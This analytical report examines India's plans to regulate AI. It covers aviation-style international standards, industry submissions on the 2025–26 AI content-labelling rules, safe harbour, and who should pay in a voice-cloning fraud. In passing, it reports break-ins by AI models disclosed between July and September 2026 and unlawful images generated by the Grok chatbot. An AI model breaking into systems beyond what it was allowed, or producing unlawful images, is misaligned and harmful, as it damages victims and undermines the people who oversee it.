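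National authorities, such as the Directorate General of Civil Aviation in India and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, enforce international safety standards. They also put pressure on each other. In January 2014 the FAA downgraded India's safety rating because it found India's oversight of its airlines inadequate, and Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in April 2015. The standards had force in this case because the United States was willing to restrict access to its large market.

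An airport slot is permission to use a crowded airport's runway and terminal at a particular time. Airline and airport trade bodies and the coordinators who allocate slots jointly publish worldwide guidelines, and national law governs how each country applies them. Slots are meant to share out scarce capacity, so they are an odd example for someone worried about accidents. An airline can generally keep a slot for the next season if it has used it at least 80% of the time, which suits established airlines but would not suit a new AI company if its industry's rules worked the same way.

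#### Where the comparison holds

Mittal's main point still holds. A passenger in Delhi can board a foreign airline's plane without studying the safety laws of the airline's home country, because that country and India follow the same minimum standards. An Indian company that buys an AI model from California or Hangzhou has no comparable standards to rely on. Shared standards could also spare developers from passing a different test in every country.

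Rivalry between the United States and China is the obvious obstacle to international AI regulation. The Business Standard editorial said regulation had to cross borders, but called it an open question how far the two countries could agree. It noted that Amodei had described China as the "toughest dilemma" for a slowdown. Two days after Mittal spoke, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that President Trump was against the idea of regulation but that China was not, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026).

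The Soviet Union did not join the International Civil Aviation Organization until 1970, so the international aviation system worked for a quarter of a century without one of the two superpowers. Countries willing to agree on AI could likewise start without waiting for everyone, though they would have less leverage if the absent country were the one that builds the leading models.

#### Where it strains

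Aviation regulators certify a type of aircraft once the manufacturer shows that its design meets the standards, and the manufacturer needs approval for significant changes afterwards. An AI model has no such fixed design, because its developer may update it every few weeks and a customer can connect it to new software that gives it abilities nobody tested. Regulators who certified only the model would learn little about an agent that a company has built on it and given access to the company's bank account.

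Even aviation has trouble with software. Boeing added an automatic control system to the 737 MAX, which regulators approved as a version of an older design. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft after the second crash, two days before the United States did. National regulators disagreed despite having common standards, and in this case it was probably better that they could act alone.

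Another difference is that India can refuse to let an aircraft land, but would find it much harder to keep out an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own computer.

Mittal's most awkward difficulty is that many aviation rules came after crashes. The United States created the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. India required airliners in its airspace to carry collision-warning equipment only after a Saudi and a Kazakh aircraft collided near Charkhi Dadri, west of Delhi, in November 1996, killing 349 people. The United States had already made such equipment compulsory for large airliners after a 1986 collision over California.

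This history can be used against the idea that regulators act in advance, but it also helps Mittal's case because it shows what a country can lose by waiting for its own accident when one has already happened elsewhere. Governments also set up ICAO before mass air travel, so that they had somewhere to agree on new rules as they learned from crashes. For AI, that would mean creating institutions early and expecting to write many of the detailed rules later. This is more modest than trying to prevent the first accident, but easier to defend against the charge of aiming at the wrong risks.

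### Altman's and Teo's versions

Two other people had used the same comparison in September. Altman concluded that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology" and that the AI industry should learn from each one, as American aviation does. He named the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board as models, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). The board investigates crashes and recommends changes, and the FAA decides which ones to turn into rules.

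Altman's version fits the history of aviation better than Mittal's, but it only works if each accident is small enough to learn from. Altman said the world should fear loss-of-control accidents, and a thorough investigation would be little comfort after a very large one. He also wanted safety work to stay ahead of the models' capabilities, and companies to slow down if they could not manage that, so he was not proposing to wait for a disaster. He and Mittal differ mainly in emphasis, and both would probably accept investigating small incidents to prevent big ones.

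Such investigations need an independent investigator. Most of what the public knows about the July, August and September incidents comes from the companies whose models caused them. The Indian guidelines committee proposed a penalty-free incident database, similar to the confidential reporting schemes that airline staff use. It would collect voluntary reports, but companies have a reason not to report embarrassing failures.

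Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, focused more on trust. In a post on 17 September, she said that thousands of standards and regulations keep air passengers safe, from how companies build aircraft to how they manage airports. Without them, she argued, neither passengers nor crew would board, and civil aviation would never have grown. Her argument is the best available answer to the worry that regulation would stifle AI. It is also close to Sinha's claim that guardrails make companies readier to use AI, though Teo applied it to public rules as well as companies' own precautions. But huge numbers of people were already using AI without comparable safeguards, so trust can't be as necessary for its growth as it was for air travel, though it may matter more for riskier uses.

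Teo said that AI would need similar arrangements "in time to come", because the safeguards for advanced AI were still being developed and needed more research and testing. Lee reported that the work to start at once was to develop ways to test AI systems, build the ability to evaluate advanced models, and give organisations guidance on using them responsibly. Singapore already had a national institute for this work and a toolkit, AI Verify, that companies can use to check whether an AI system's results are fair and robust.

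Of the three versions, hers would be the easiest for India to act on. The government could give its AI Safety Institute the resources the guidelines committee requested, and it would not have to wait for Washington and Beijing to agree or for the consultation paper to appear. The institute's tests might then give lawmakers a better idea of which accidents any later law should try to prevent.

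## What other companies and trade associations asked for

Sinha and Mittal both speak for Airtel, and one telecom group's views are weak evidence of what the rest of Indian business wanted. Other companies' views on the plan are harder to establish, but their views on an earlier set of AI rules requiring labels on AI-made content are on record in some detail.

### Responses to the plan itself

Four associations might have been expected to comment on the plan. Nasscom represents the technology industry, and the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI) represents online businesses, including large social media companies. The Confederation of Indian Industry and the Federation of Indian Chambers of Commerce and Industry represent business in general. Statements by any of them about Vaishnaw's announcement are hard to find, which is weak evidence that they made none and doesn't show what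 they thought of the plan. They may have written to the ministry privately or been waiting for the paper.

Nasscom made two requests about AI that were not responses to the plan. In June, it discussed AI governance at a closed-door meeting it held with a United Nations human rights project, and IANS's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026) quotes it as wanting frameworks that are "workable on the ground". Free Press Journal's *Nasscom Proposes 3-Year Government-Backed AI Scheme To Accelerate India's Tech Industry Growth* (2026) reports a more specific request, for a scheme in the 2027–28 budget to help technology firms develop AI products and retrain their staff.

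That autumn, Brad Smith of Microsoft called for global regulation, and James Manyika of Google called for regulation in general terms. Both companies do business in India and may well have views on an Indian law, but these remarks don't show what those views are.

### The draft labelling rules of October 2025

A year before Vaishnaw's speech, the ministry had given companies a much more definite proposal to respond to. MeitY's draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) would have required labels on AI-made content and added to the due diligence that intermediaries must carry out to keep their safe harbour.

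The draft covered any information that someone created or altered with a computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". It was not limited to video and sound, or to content that might deceive anybody, so it arguably included an email that a chatbot had edited.

Intermediaries that offered tools for making such content would have had to put a prominent label or identifier on every item, and could not have let users remove it. The label would have had to cover at least 10% of the visual display. For audio, the notice would have had to come in the first 10% of the running time, which is the first six minutes of an hour-long podcast. The wording left it unclear whether the notice had to fill that time or only appear within it.

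Chambers' *India tightens oversight on AI generated content under IT rules* (2026) defines large social media platforms as those with more than 5 million registered users in India. These platforms would also have had to ask users whether each upload was AI-made, check the answers with technical tools, and label the content accordingly. A platform that knowingly let unlabelled content through would have failed in its due diligence.

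### The case for light regulation

Several associations also argued for light regulation more generally in their comments on this draft. They were writing about labels in 2025, so their arguments were not a response to the 2026 plan.

Aryan, in *AI content norms unimplementable*, reported that IAMAI considered the Information Technology Act, the rules under it and the criminal code enough to deal with synthetic content. IAMAI warned that a separate clause could "expand or duplicate obligations", and wanted the ministry to have unlawful content removed whatever technology had produced it. A forged video of a famous banker recommending a fake investment, for example, is fraud whether the forger used AI or hired a lookalike, so a special rule for AI gives honest companies more to do without outlawing anything new. The government was in a weak position to disagree, because eight days before Aryan's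 report it had launched guidelines stating that there was no need for a separate AI law.

But the criminal law usually acts after the victim has lost the money, and only if the police can find the forger. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, defended labels as a way to warn people earlier. In remarks reported by LexisNexis, he said labels let people know that content "is not masquerading as the truth". That is fair, but a forger can avoid the label by using software that doesn't apply one. The government later rejected IAMAI's broader point too, when it changed its mind and supported the idea of an AI law.

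Some critics outside industry thought existing law was weaker than IAMAI supposed. SFLC.in, a digital rights group, was firmer than the guidelines committee about services that generate content from a user's prompt. It argued that they are not intermediaries, so the rules for intermediaries don't apply to them and the government would have to amend the Act itself. If this is right, existing law has a large gap that the ministry could not have closed with labelling rules. IT for Change, a research and advocacy group, also thought the rules could not replace a comprehensive framework for AI. It considered labels and user declarations inadequate against viral content.

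Another argument for light regulation concerned small firms. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body for data protection that Nasscom set up, warned that fixed label sizes and compulsory audio notices could place "disproportionate burdens on smaller platforms and creators", as DSCI put it. The reasoning is familiar from other kinds of regulation. If a labelling system costs 10 million rupees a year to run whatever the size of the company, it takes 10% of the revenue of a firm that earns 100 million rupees and 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns 100 billion. (These figures are invented.)

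Krishnan answered that the companies concerned were large and had the technical know-how. That was true of the platforms with over 5 million users, but the draft set no minimum size for the companies that offered the tools. A three-person startup with a video-editing app could therefore have had the same labelling duty as Google. The ministry could have exempted small firms, but a small firm's app can still produce forged nude pictures of thousands of people. An exemption makes more sense for record-keeping than for measures that prevent serious harm.

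The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, argued that obligations should depend on risk and that compliance measures should match "demonstrable harm rather than the mere use of a technology" (BSA, 2025). DSCI suggested how this might work, with the strongest duties, including visible labels and embedded records of origin, applying to realistic impersonations, financial fraud and sexual images made without consent. Satire that people might mistake for fact would need only a label giving context and the usual complaints procedure.

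This is probably the most persuasive argument, and SFLC.in also thought the draft's definition was too broad. But it is hard to decide which category something belongs in. A convincing parody of a politician in the week before an election is both satire and a realistic impersonation. It may also be an attempt to manipulate voters, and a platform may have only minutes to classify it.

BSA asked the ministry to exclude content generated within businesses, arguing that business software poses little risk to the public. That argument suits BSA's members, many of which sell such software, but employees can post videos they make at work anywhere. BSA also wanted a company that uses an AI tool to serve its own customers, rather than the tool's supplier, to be responsible for labels.

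### Objections to the labels themselves

IAMAI called the draft "unimplementable". It said labelling technology was not yet reliable, did not work across different services and did not protect privacy well enough. It also gave examples of what the definition would get wrong, such as a colour-corrected photograph, which looks authentic but misleads nobody, and a parody, which may look inauthentic on purpose.

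BSA was more conciliatory. It supported tools that show where content came from, but it opposed compulsory visible labels because anyone can remove them with basic editing software and they might make Indian works less attractive than foreign ones. It preferred machine-readable data inside the file and wanted the ministry to accept C2PA, an open technical standard for recording how someone made and edited a piece of content. It also wanted the ministry to drop the ban on letting users remove labels, since a developer can't easily police what its customers' customers do.

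DSCI doubted that the extra duties on large platforms were lawful. It thought that making platforms screen users' speech by checking every upload before publication might conflict with the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, which limited when a platform has to take content down. DSCI preferred the existing system, in which platforms act after they receive a notice.

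### What the ministry changed

The ministry issued the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. The text in The Gazette of India (2026) differs a good deal from the draft.

| Issue | Draft of October 2025 | What associations wanted | Final rules of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Anything altered by computer that reasonably appears authentic | A narrower definition | Realistic audio or images of people or events, with exemptions for routine editing |
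| Size of label | At least 10% of the display | No fixed size; BSA wanted no compulsory visible label | A prominent label of no fixed size |
| Data embedded in the file | An alternative to a label, but users had to be able to see or hear it | Permission to use it instead of a visible label | Compulsory as well as the label, where technically feasible |
| Letting users remove labels | Banned | BSA wanted no ban | Banned |
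| Checking users' declarations | Compulsory for large platforms | DSCI preferred action after a notice | Compulsory for large platforms |
| Time to remove unlawful content after an official order | No change from 36 hours | Not under consultation | Three hours |

The associations had the most success with the definition. It no longer covers text, and the exemptions for good-faith editing include "colour adjustment" and "noise reduction", which match IAMAI's two examples of harmless changes, so the ministry had presumably read its submission. But SFLC.in had also complained about the definition, and the ministry gave no reasons for the changes in the notification, so it is impossible to say how much industry influenced them.

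The final rules are stricter than the draft on several other points. An intermediary that offers a tool for making synthetic content must now use technical measures to stop users from making unlawful material with it, such as child sexual abuse images, false documents and deceptive depictions of real people. The draft's labelling duties applied to services that help people create or alter synthetic content, and the ministry extended them to services that help people publish, transmit or share it. Read literally, that might include a telecom network such as Airtel's, although it is hard to see how a network could label an encrypted video it carries.

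The three-hour limit may be the most expensive change for a small platform, and it applies to all unlawful content, including content made without AI. Under the earlier 36-hour limit, someone could check for official orders once a day. To respond within three hours, a platform needs someone on duty at all times, which takes four people working 42 hours a week each. The draft didn't include the three-hour limit, so no association could object to it when commenting on the draft.

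The ministry also left companies little time to prepare. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), which corrected references to criminal statutes in the notification, is dated 26 February, six days after the rules took effect. In August, the junior minister Jitin Prasada defended the rules in the lower house, saying they addressed the harms of deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). He mentioned synthetic text among the threats, although the rules' final definition leaves it out.

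### The next round of amendments

The ministry published further draft amendments on 30 March 2026, less than six weeks after the new rules took effect. Three weeks later it added a proposal on how long labels must be shown, having dropped a fixed label size in February. ThePrint reported that a label would have to stay clearly visible "throughout the duration of the content", so a notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. JSA's *Continuous AI labelling norms to raise compliance bar, costs* (2026) mentions concerns about feasibility, the cost to creators and the effect on creative work. It is unclear whether this proposal has become law.

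The associations objected most strongly to another proposal in the package, which would have required intermediaries to follow the ministry's written advisories, codes of practice and guidelines as part of their due diligence. A company that ignored one could lose its safe harbour. Chambers reports that IAMAI wanted the ministry to withdraw this proposal entirely. The Broadband India Forum, another industry body, said that only formally notified rules should bind companies.

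They objected partly on democratic grounds, because officials could create binding duties without going through Parliament. The ministry did propose limiting this power by requiring each instruction to cite its legal basis and be consistent with the Act. The power would also let officials respond to a new kind of deepfake within days, which may be why the ministry wanted it. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported on 22 August that the ministry might bring the clause into force separately.

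This dispute also matters for a future AI law. The government's AI guidelines recommend voluntary codes, and companies that accept one may reasonably want to know who can make it binding and whether anyone will consult them first.

### How much a general welcome is worth

BSA opened its submission by welcoming the ministry's initiative, then asked for five changes, several of them to central parts of the draft. DSCI said it appreciated the effort to curb malicious content, then raised a concern about each clause it discussed. This praise was not dishonest, since a company can want the government to act against deepfakes and still oppose a label covering a tenth of the screen. But anyone who read only the opening lines would badly misjudge how much of the draft the associations supported. Sinha's description of the consultation paper as a step in the right direction and Mittal's call for early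 regulation are similar opening lines.

Indian business won't necessarily oppose whatever the government proposes next. The 2025 draft was unusually broad, and even a digital rights group with no products to sell objected to its definition. Consultations also attract complaints, because companies have little reason to write to the ministry about clauses they like. Much of the opposition came from associations that represent social media platforms and software companies, many of them foreign. An Indian bank or hospital chain might not mind a labelling rule but could object strongly to a rule on automated decisions.

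The comments on the 2025 draft also predate the break-ins by AI models that came to light between July and September 2026. Those break-ins may have changed some companies' minds about regulation. OpenAI, which disclosed the first one, was a member of BSA when BSA asked the ministry for lighter rules.

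## Vaishnaw's demand that industry carry most of the responsibility

In a speech on 8 October, Vaishnaw said that "the bulk of the responsibility has to be on industry," according to Free Press Journal. The speech contained much less for companies to dispute than the draft labelling rules had.

The New Indian Express quotes a slightly different sentence, "The industry has to take the primary responsibility", and reports that he tied it to concerns such as deepfakes, cybersecurity and psychological disorders. He may well have said both this and the version about the bulk of the responsibility, but the two could mean different things in law. Companies with the bulk of the responsibility carry most of it, whereas companies with primary responsibility are the first that a victim turns to, and the state or an insurer might cover what they can't pay. *India to release AI regulation consultation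 paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) quotes him as referring to "a bulk of these regulations" and describes a significant role for industry in implementing them. That would be a smaller demand, since any company that obeys a rule is helping to implement it.

The demand fits Vaishnaw's techno-legal approach, in which regulation depends partly on safeguards inside products, so the companies that make those products have to do much of the work. But he didn't expect them to do all of it. News On AIR's *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach* (2026) reported in January that India was developing tools to reduce bias, detect deepfakes and ensure "proper unlearning" (removing information or abilities from a model) before deployment.

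On 23 October Vaishnaw called for a law, which made his demand only a little more precise. The responsibility was now more likely to become a legal duty than to remain a moral one, but he didn't explain how a law would divide it.

### Which companies, and responsible for what

The harms Vaishnaw listed involve different kinds of company. If a chatbot worsens a user's mental illness, the obvious companies to hold responsible are its developer and the company that offers it. Deepfakes spread through social platforms, which are intermediaries. A cyberattack might involve the developer of the AI model the attacker used, the maker of the flawed software, and a victim that had put off installing an update. Free Press Journal took the minister to mean businesses "developing and deploying" AI, which would exclude a telecom network that merely carries a deepfake.

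"Responsibility" is just as unclear. It could mean preventing harm, for example by testing a product before release, compensating the victim, or paying a penalty to the state. These don't always go together. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act allows penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees for a company that fails to protect people's data, but the money goes to the government, not the people whose data leaked.

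Vaishnaw was talking about managing risks, so he probably meant responsibility for preventing harm. A company could accept that fairly easily, especially if it already tests its products. It would want to know much more before agreeing to compensate everyone its product harmed.

### The reasons for putting it on companies

The published accounts of the speech include little of Vaishnaw's reasoning, but there is a good case for the demand. Companies know more about their own systems than officials do, and they can change them. In the dispute over unlawful images from Grok, the chatbot on the social platform X, the IT ministry called the platform's reply "inadequate", according to Supreme Court Observer. The ministry wanted details of the preventive measures in Grok's architecture, data inputs and filters, which only the company could change.

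Companies also profit from their products, and they may neglect harm that falls on other people. Suppose that one in every 10,000 voices people copy with an app ends up in a fraud that costs somebody 100,000 rupees. The average loss is then 10 rupees per copied voice. If checking for the speaker's consent costs 2 rupees and prevents half the frauds, it saves the public 5 rupees each time. But a company that never pays for the frauds would save 2 rupees by leaving the check out. (These figures are invented.)

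The problem is smaller when a company suffers the harm itself. Nadkarni, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, cites IBM's finding that a data breach cost an Indian organisation 255 million rupees on average. Organisations without AI and automation in their security lost 316 million, compared with 213 million for those that used them extensively. IBM sells security products, and the better-protected organisations may differ in other ways, but losses like these give a company a reason to defend itself even if no law requires it. The maker of a voice-cloning app may not have a similar reason to protect the app's victims.

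The Indian Supreme Court used much the same reasoning in 1986, after oleum gas leaked from a factory in Delhi. In *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India*, it held that an enterprise engaged in a hazardous activity must compensate the people it harms even if it took every care. The court reasoned that the enterprise profits from the activity and is best able to discover and guard against the danger. Judges might not apply this rule to a voice app, but Parliament could adopt a similar one for some kinds of AI.

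The day before Vaishnaw spoke, Hindustan Times' *Preventing a Jurassic Park moment for AI* (2026) argued that the best way to handle the cost of overseeing AI was to make AI companies liable for their products, as in other industries. This would save the government money on inspectors. However, the threat of liability works only if victims can realistically win in court, and Indian courts have a backlog of tens of millions of cases. Liability also offers poor protection against an accident large enough to bankrupt the company.

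### Safe harbour and its conditions

Safe harbour, under section 79 of the Information Technology Act, already protects many companies from this kind of responsibility. Outlook Business' *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it* explains that it was meant to let the internet grow without holding platforms responsible for everything their users did.

Safe harbour protects services that play a passive part. In general, the intermediary must not start the transmission, choose who receives it or change what it contains. It must also carry out government-prescribed due diligence and remove unlawful content after a court order or official notice. A company that loses safe harbour loses a defence, but someone must still show that it broke a law or owes damages.

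Generative AI fits these conditions badly because a chatbot that invents an accusation against somebody produces the words itself, whereas a video site that hosts a forged clip is carrying a user's content. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* say that safe harbour would probably not apply to many systems that generate or modify content.

In July 2026 Manish Tewari, a member of the lower house, asked the government whether chatbots qualify as intermediaries. The junior minister Jitin Prasada replied that it depends on what the service does, according to Outlook India's *Generative AI safe harbour status dependent on function*. Tewari also asked about separate rules for services that create material and those that host it, and the government said only that it was still consulting. Prasada's answer is legally reasonable, but it doesn't give startups much help with planning.

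A legal analysis on Mondaq offers a more practical test. A platform that only hosts an AI tool that another company developed and runs may keep its safe harbour, but one that builds its own AI into its service has a weaker claim. This makes sense because the second platform is no longer just passing on what someone else made.

### What regulators already expect

The guidelines committee wanted "graded" liability, in which a company's responsibility depends on the function it performs, the risk it could anticipate and the care it took. A hospital using AI to diagnose cancer would bear more responsibility than a shop using it to suggest shoes. The committee listed clear liability regimes among its short-term priorities, but in August 2026 Nadkarni still counted responsibility and redress among the basic legal questions facing the government.

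The committee also recognised that an AI system can cause harm despite reasonable precautions. It noted a Reserve Bank committee's call for a "tolerant" attitude to first-time or one-off errors in finance, but insisted on the rule of law. Tolerance is easier to defend for penalties than for compensation. A bank's first mistake costs the customer as much as its second, so a regulator could waive the fine and still make the bank compensate the customer.

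India's securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), has taken a simpler position. SEBI's *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*, a December 2024 memorandum to its board, proposed amending three sets of regulations to make stock exchanges, brokers and other regulated firms responsible for the AI tools they use, whether they built or bought them. SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, announced further guidelines on 19 August 2026. According to Outlook Money's *Sebi to issue AI/ML guidelines for capital markets*, these would include human oversight and emergency "kill switches", and regulated firms would remain fully liable for the tools they deploy.

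SEBI's position makes clear which company an investor should complain to. She knows who her broker is, but she may not know whose model the broker uses. SEBI also has direct power over brokers, and would find it much harder to discipline a developer in California.

### Three objections

#### Deployers can't inspect what they buy

A broker that buys access to an AI model can't see how the developer trained it and may not hear about an update until something breaks. ASIFMA, which represents financial firms in Asia, wanted liability shared among companies, from those that build a model to those that use it, according to Bharucha & Partners' *Can SEBI foster AI innovation while safeguarding investor interests*.

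But a broker can still test the model on its own cases, limit what the model may do without approval and refuse to use it for decisions it handles badly. It can also ask the developer to promise in the contract to cover losses from defects. A large bank might get such a promise, but a small broker will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms. The law could address this by making the broker pay the investor first, then letting it recover the money from a developer whose defect caused the loss.

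#### Small firms can't bear unlimited liability

One serious claim could bankrupt a startup, and fear of such a claim could discourage people from founding one. Parliament could cap small firms' liability or require them to buy insurance. An insurer would charge more to cover a dangerous product, so the firm would still have a reason to make it safer.

However, if a startup's liability is capped at 1 million rupees and its product costs someone 5 million, the victim bears the other 4 million unless a public or industry fund pays. A large company might also put its riskiest product into a small subsidiary to benefit from the cap. It may be better to limit penalties and paperwork for small firms than to limit what their victims can recover.

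#### The state still has to police crime

Companies can't arrest a fraudster, search a house or ask a foreign government to extradite someone. If ministers treat AI fraud as industry's problem, the police may get less money for work that nobody else can do.

Vaishnaw asked industry to take most of the responsibility, which leaves some for the state, and the government was already doing part of the work. IANS's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026) reported that the government had approved 13 responsible AI projects and held 6,650 cybersecurity workshops, which reached more than 1.1 million people. But relying on the state alone burdens victims. Nadkarni reports that in August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes about a government minister and asked why they could not deal effectively with clearly abusive material without making the victim go to court.

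### A cloned voice and a bank transfer

Suppose a fraudster finds a video of a man online and copies his voice with an app that runs on another company's speech model. The fraudster phones the man's mother and says, in her son's voice, that he has had an accident and needs 100,000 rupees. She sends the money from her bank to an account at another bank, and the fraudster empties the account within minutes.

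Lahoti, the telecom regulator's chairman, said in September that a fraud may start with a communication, involve an impersonated identity and end in a financial transaction, Business Standard reported. Several companies therefore have a chance to stop it.

#### What each company could have prevented

The model's developer could have added an inaudible watermark to everything the model produced and checked which companies it was selling access to. If it had released the model for anyone to download, it would have had much less control. Either way, it would have known nothing about the mother.

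The app maker had a better chance. It could have required the speaker to read out a random sentence before it copied his voice, a check that a fraudster with only an old video would struggle to pass. It could also have kept records linking each copied voice to a paying customer, to give the police a lead.

The telecom network could have warned the mother if the fraudster's number had been making hundreds of short calls. Detecting the fake voice would be harder. IANS reported that a government-backed project at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur was working on real-time detection of voice deepfakes. But somebody would have to analyse the sound of private calls, perhaps on the customer's own phone and with her permission. If the fraudster had used an encrypted messaging app, the network couldn't have read the data it carried.

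Even a very good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 calls in 10 million use a cloned voice, and the detector correctly identifies 99% of both fake and real voices. It would catch 99 of the fraudulent calls but also flag about 100,000 genuine ones, or roughly 1,000 for each fraud it caught. A network could reasonably show a warning on that evidence, but it shouldn't cut off the call. Lahoti warned that wrongly identifying a legitimate customer as harmful could disrupt services or deny people access.

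The mother's bank could see, without hearing the call, that she was sending an unusual amount to someone she had never paid before. It could have held the payment for an hour and told her to ring her son on his usual number. The fraudster's bank could have noticed that money was leaving the account as soon as it arrived. But holding payments would also delay a mother whose son really is in hospital.

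#### Who would pay

The fraudster owes the mother her money under any rule, but the police may never find him. The table shows who would bear the loss if they don't. For the shared scheme, it assumes that the law sets the app maker's share at 40%, each bank's at 20%, and the developer's and the network's at 10% each.

| Rule | If the app maker carelessly skipped the consent check | If every company took reasonable care |
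|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | App maker pays 100,000 rupees | Mother loses 100,000 rupees |
| Strict liability for the app maker | App maker pays 100,000 | App maker pays 100,000 |
| Strict liability for her bank | Her bank pays 100,000 and might recover it from the app maker | Her bank pays 100,000 |
| Shared scheme | App maker pays 40,000, the banks 20,000 each, the developer and network 10,000 each | The same |

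Under fault-based liability, the mother has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. This is fair to careful companies, which don't have to pay, but she may have no way of finding out which app the fraudster used. If the app maker is strictly liable, she doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she still has to identify the app. Strict liability also gives the app maker a reason to invent better checks, even if its existing ones are reasonable.

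Strict liability for the bank is much easier for her, because she knows which bank she uses. But the bank pays for frauds that began with someone else's product, and will probably pass the cost on to all its customers. Some customers might also become less careful. Britain has had a version of this rule since October 2024. Banks must reimburse most victims of such scams up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. They can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent.

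A shared scheme gives every company some reason to prevent fraud, though the network might complain about paying for a call it could not have recognised as fake. If nobody can identify the app, half the money is also missing, because neither the app maker nor the developer can be asked for its share. The guidelines committee's graded system would adjust each company's share to the care it took. But if careful companies owe nothing, the mother again loses everything whenever every company was careful. A graded system needs a minimum share, or a fund, to avoid this.

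Since December 2024, Singapore has included telecom companies in a scheme for sharing losses from certain phishing scams. The bank pays if it failed in its duties. If only the telecom company failed, it pays. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss. The scheme doesn't cover payments that the victim authorised, so it wouldn't help the mother in this example.

The mother would probably be best off if her bank repaid her quickly and then recovered what it could from any company at fault. Vaishnaw's sentence doesn't indicate whether he wants this rule or another. Industry bears the whole loss in seven of the eight cases in the table, but an app maker and a bank would disagree strongly about which of those seven to choose.

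### Airtel's place in the example

If the mother were an Airtel customer, Airtel would have carried the call. It would probably have safe harbour for what the fraudster said, because it didn't start the call, choose whom he rang or change his words.

Airtel also uses AI to flag spam calls, and the warning label on a call is Airtel's own statement, not a customer's. If the system wrongly labelled a clinic's number as spam, the clinic might lose patients, and safe harbour for other people's content would be little help to Airtel. Lahoti wanted operators to assess the risks of the AI they use, test models before deployment and log the models' decisions. He also asked whether operators could quickly override a wrong decision.

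Responsibility for a missed fraud is harder to assign. If Airtel had to pay whenever its filter missed one, a network with no filter could be at less risk of lawsuits than one with a good but imperfect filter. It would make more sense to require every network to run a reasonable filter and penalise those that don't.

The group also has a payments bank, so Airtel could be the bank in the example. As a network it would want to keep safe harbour, and as a bank it would want the app maker to pay. As a company that uses AI, it would want developers to share the liability for their models.

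Neither Sinha nor Mittal directly answered Vaishnaw's demand in published reports of their remarks. Sinha's advice on guardrails is compatible with a duty to prevent harm, but it doesn't cover what a company owes a stranger who loses money. Mittal's support for early, international rules doesn't show whether he thinks Airtel, its suppliers or the state should pay when something goes wrong.
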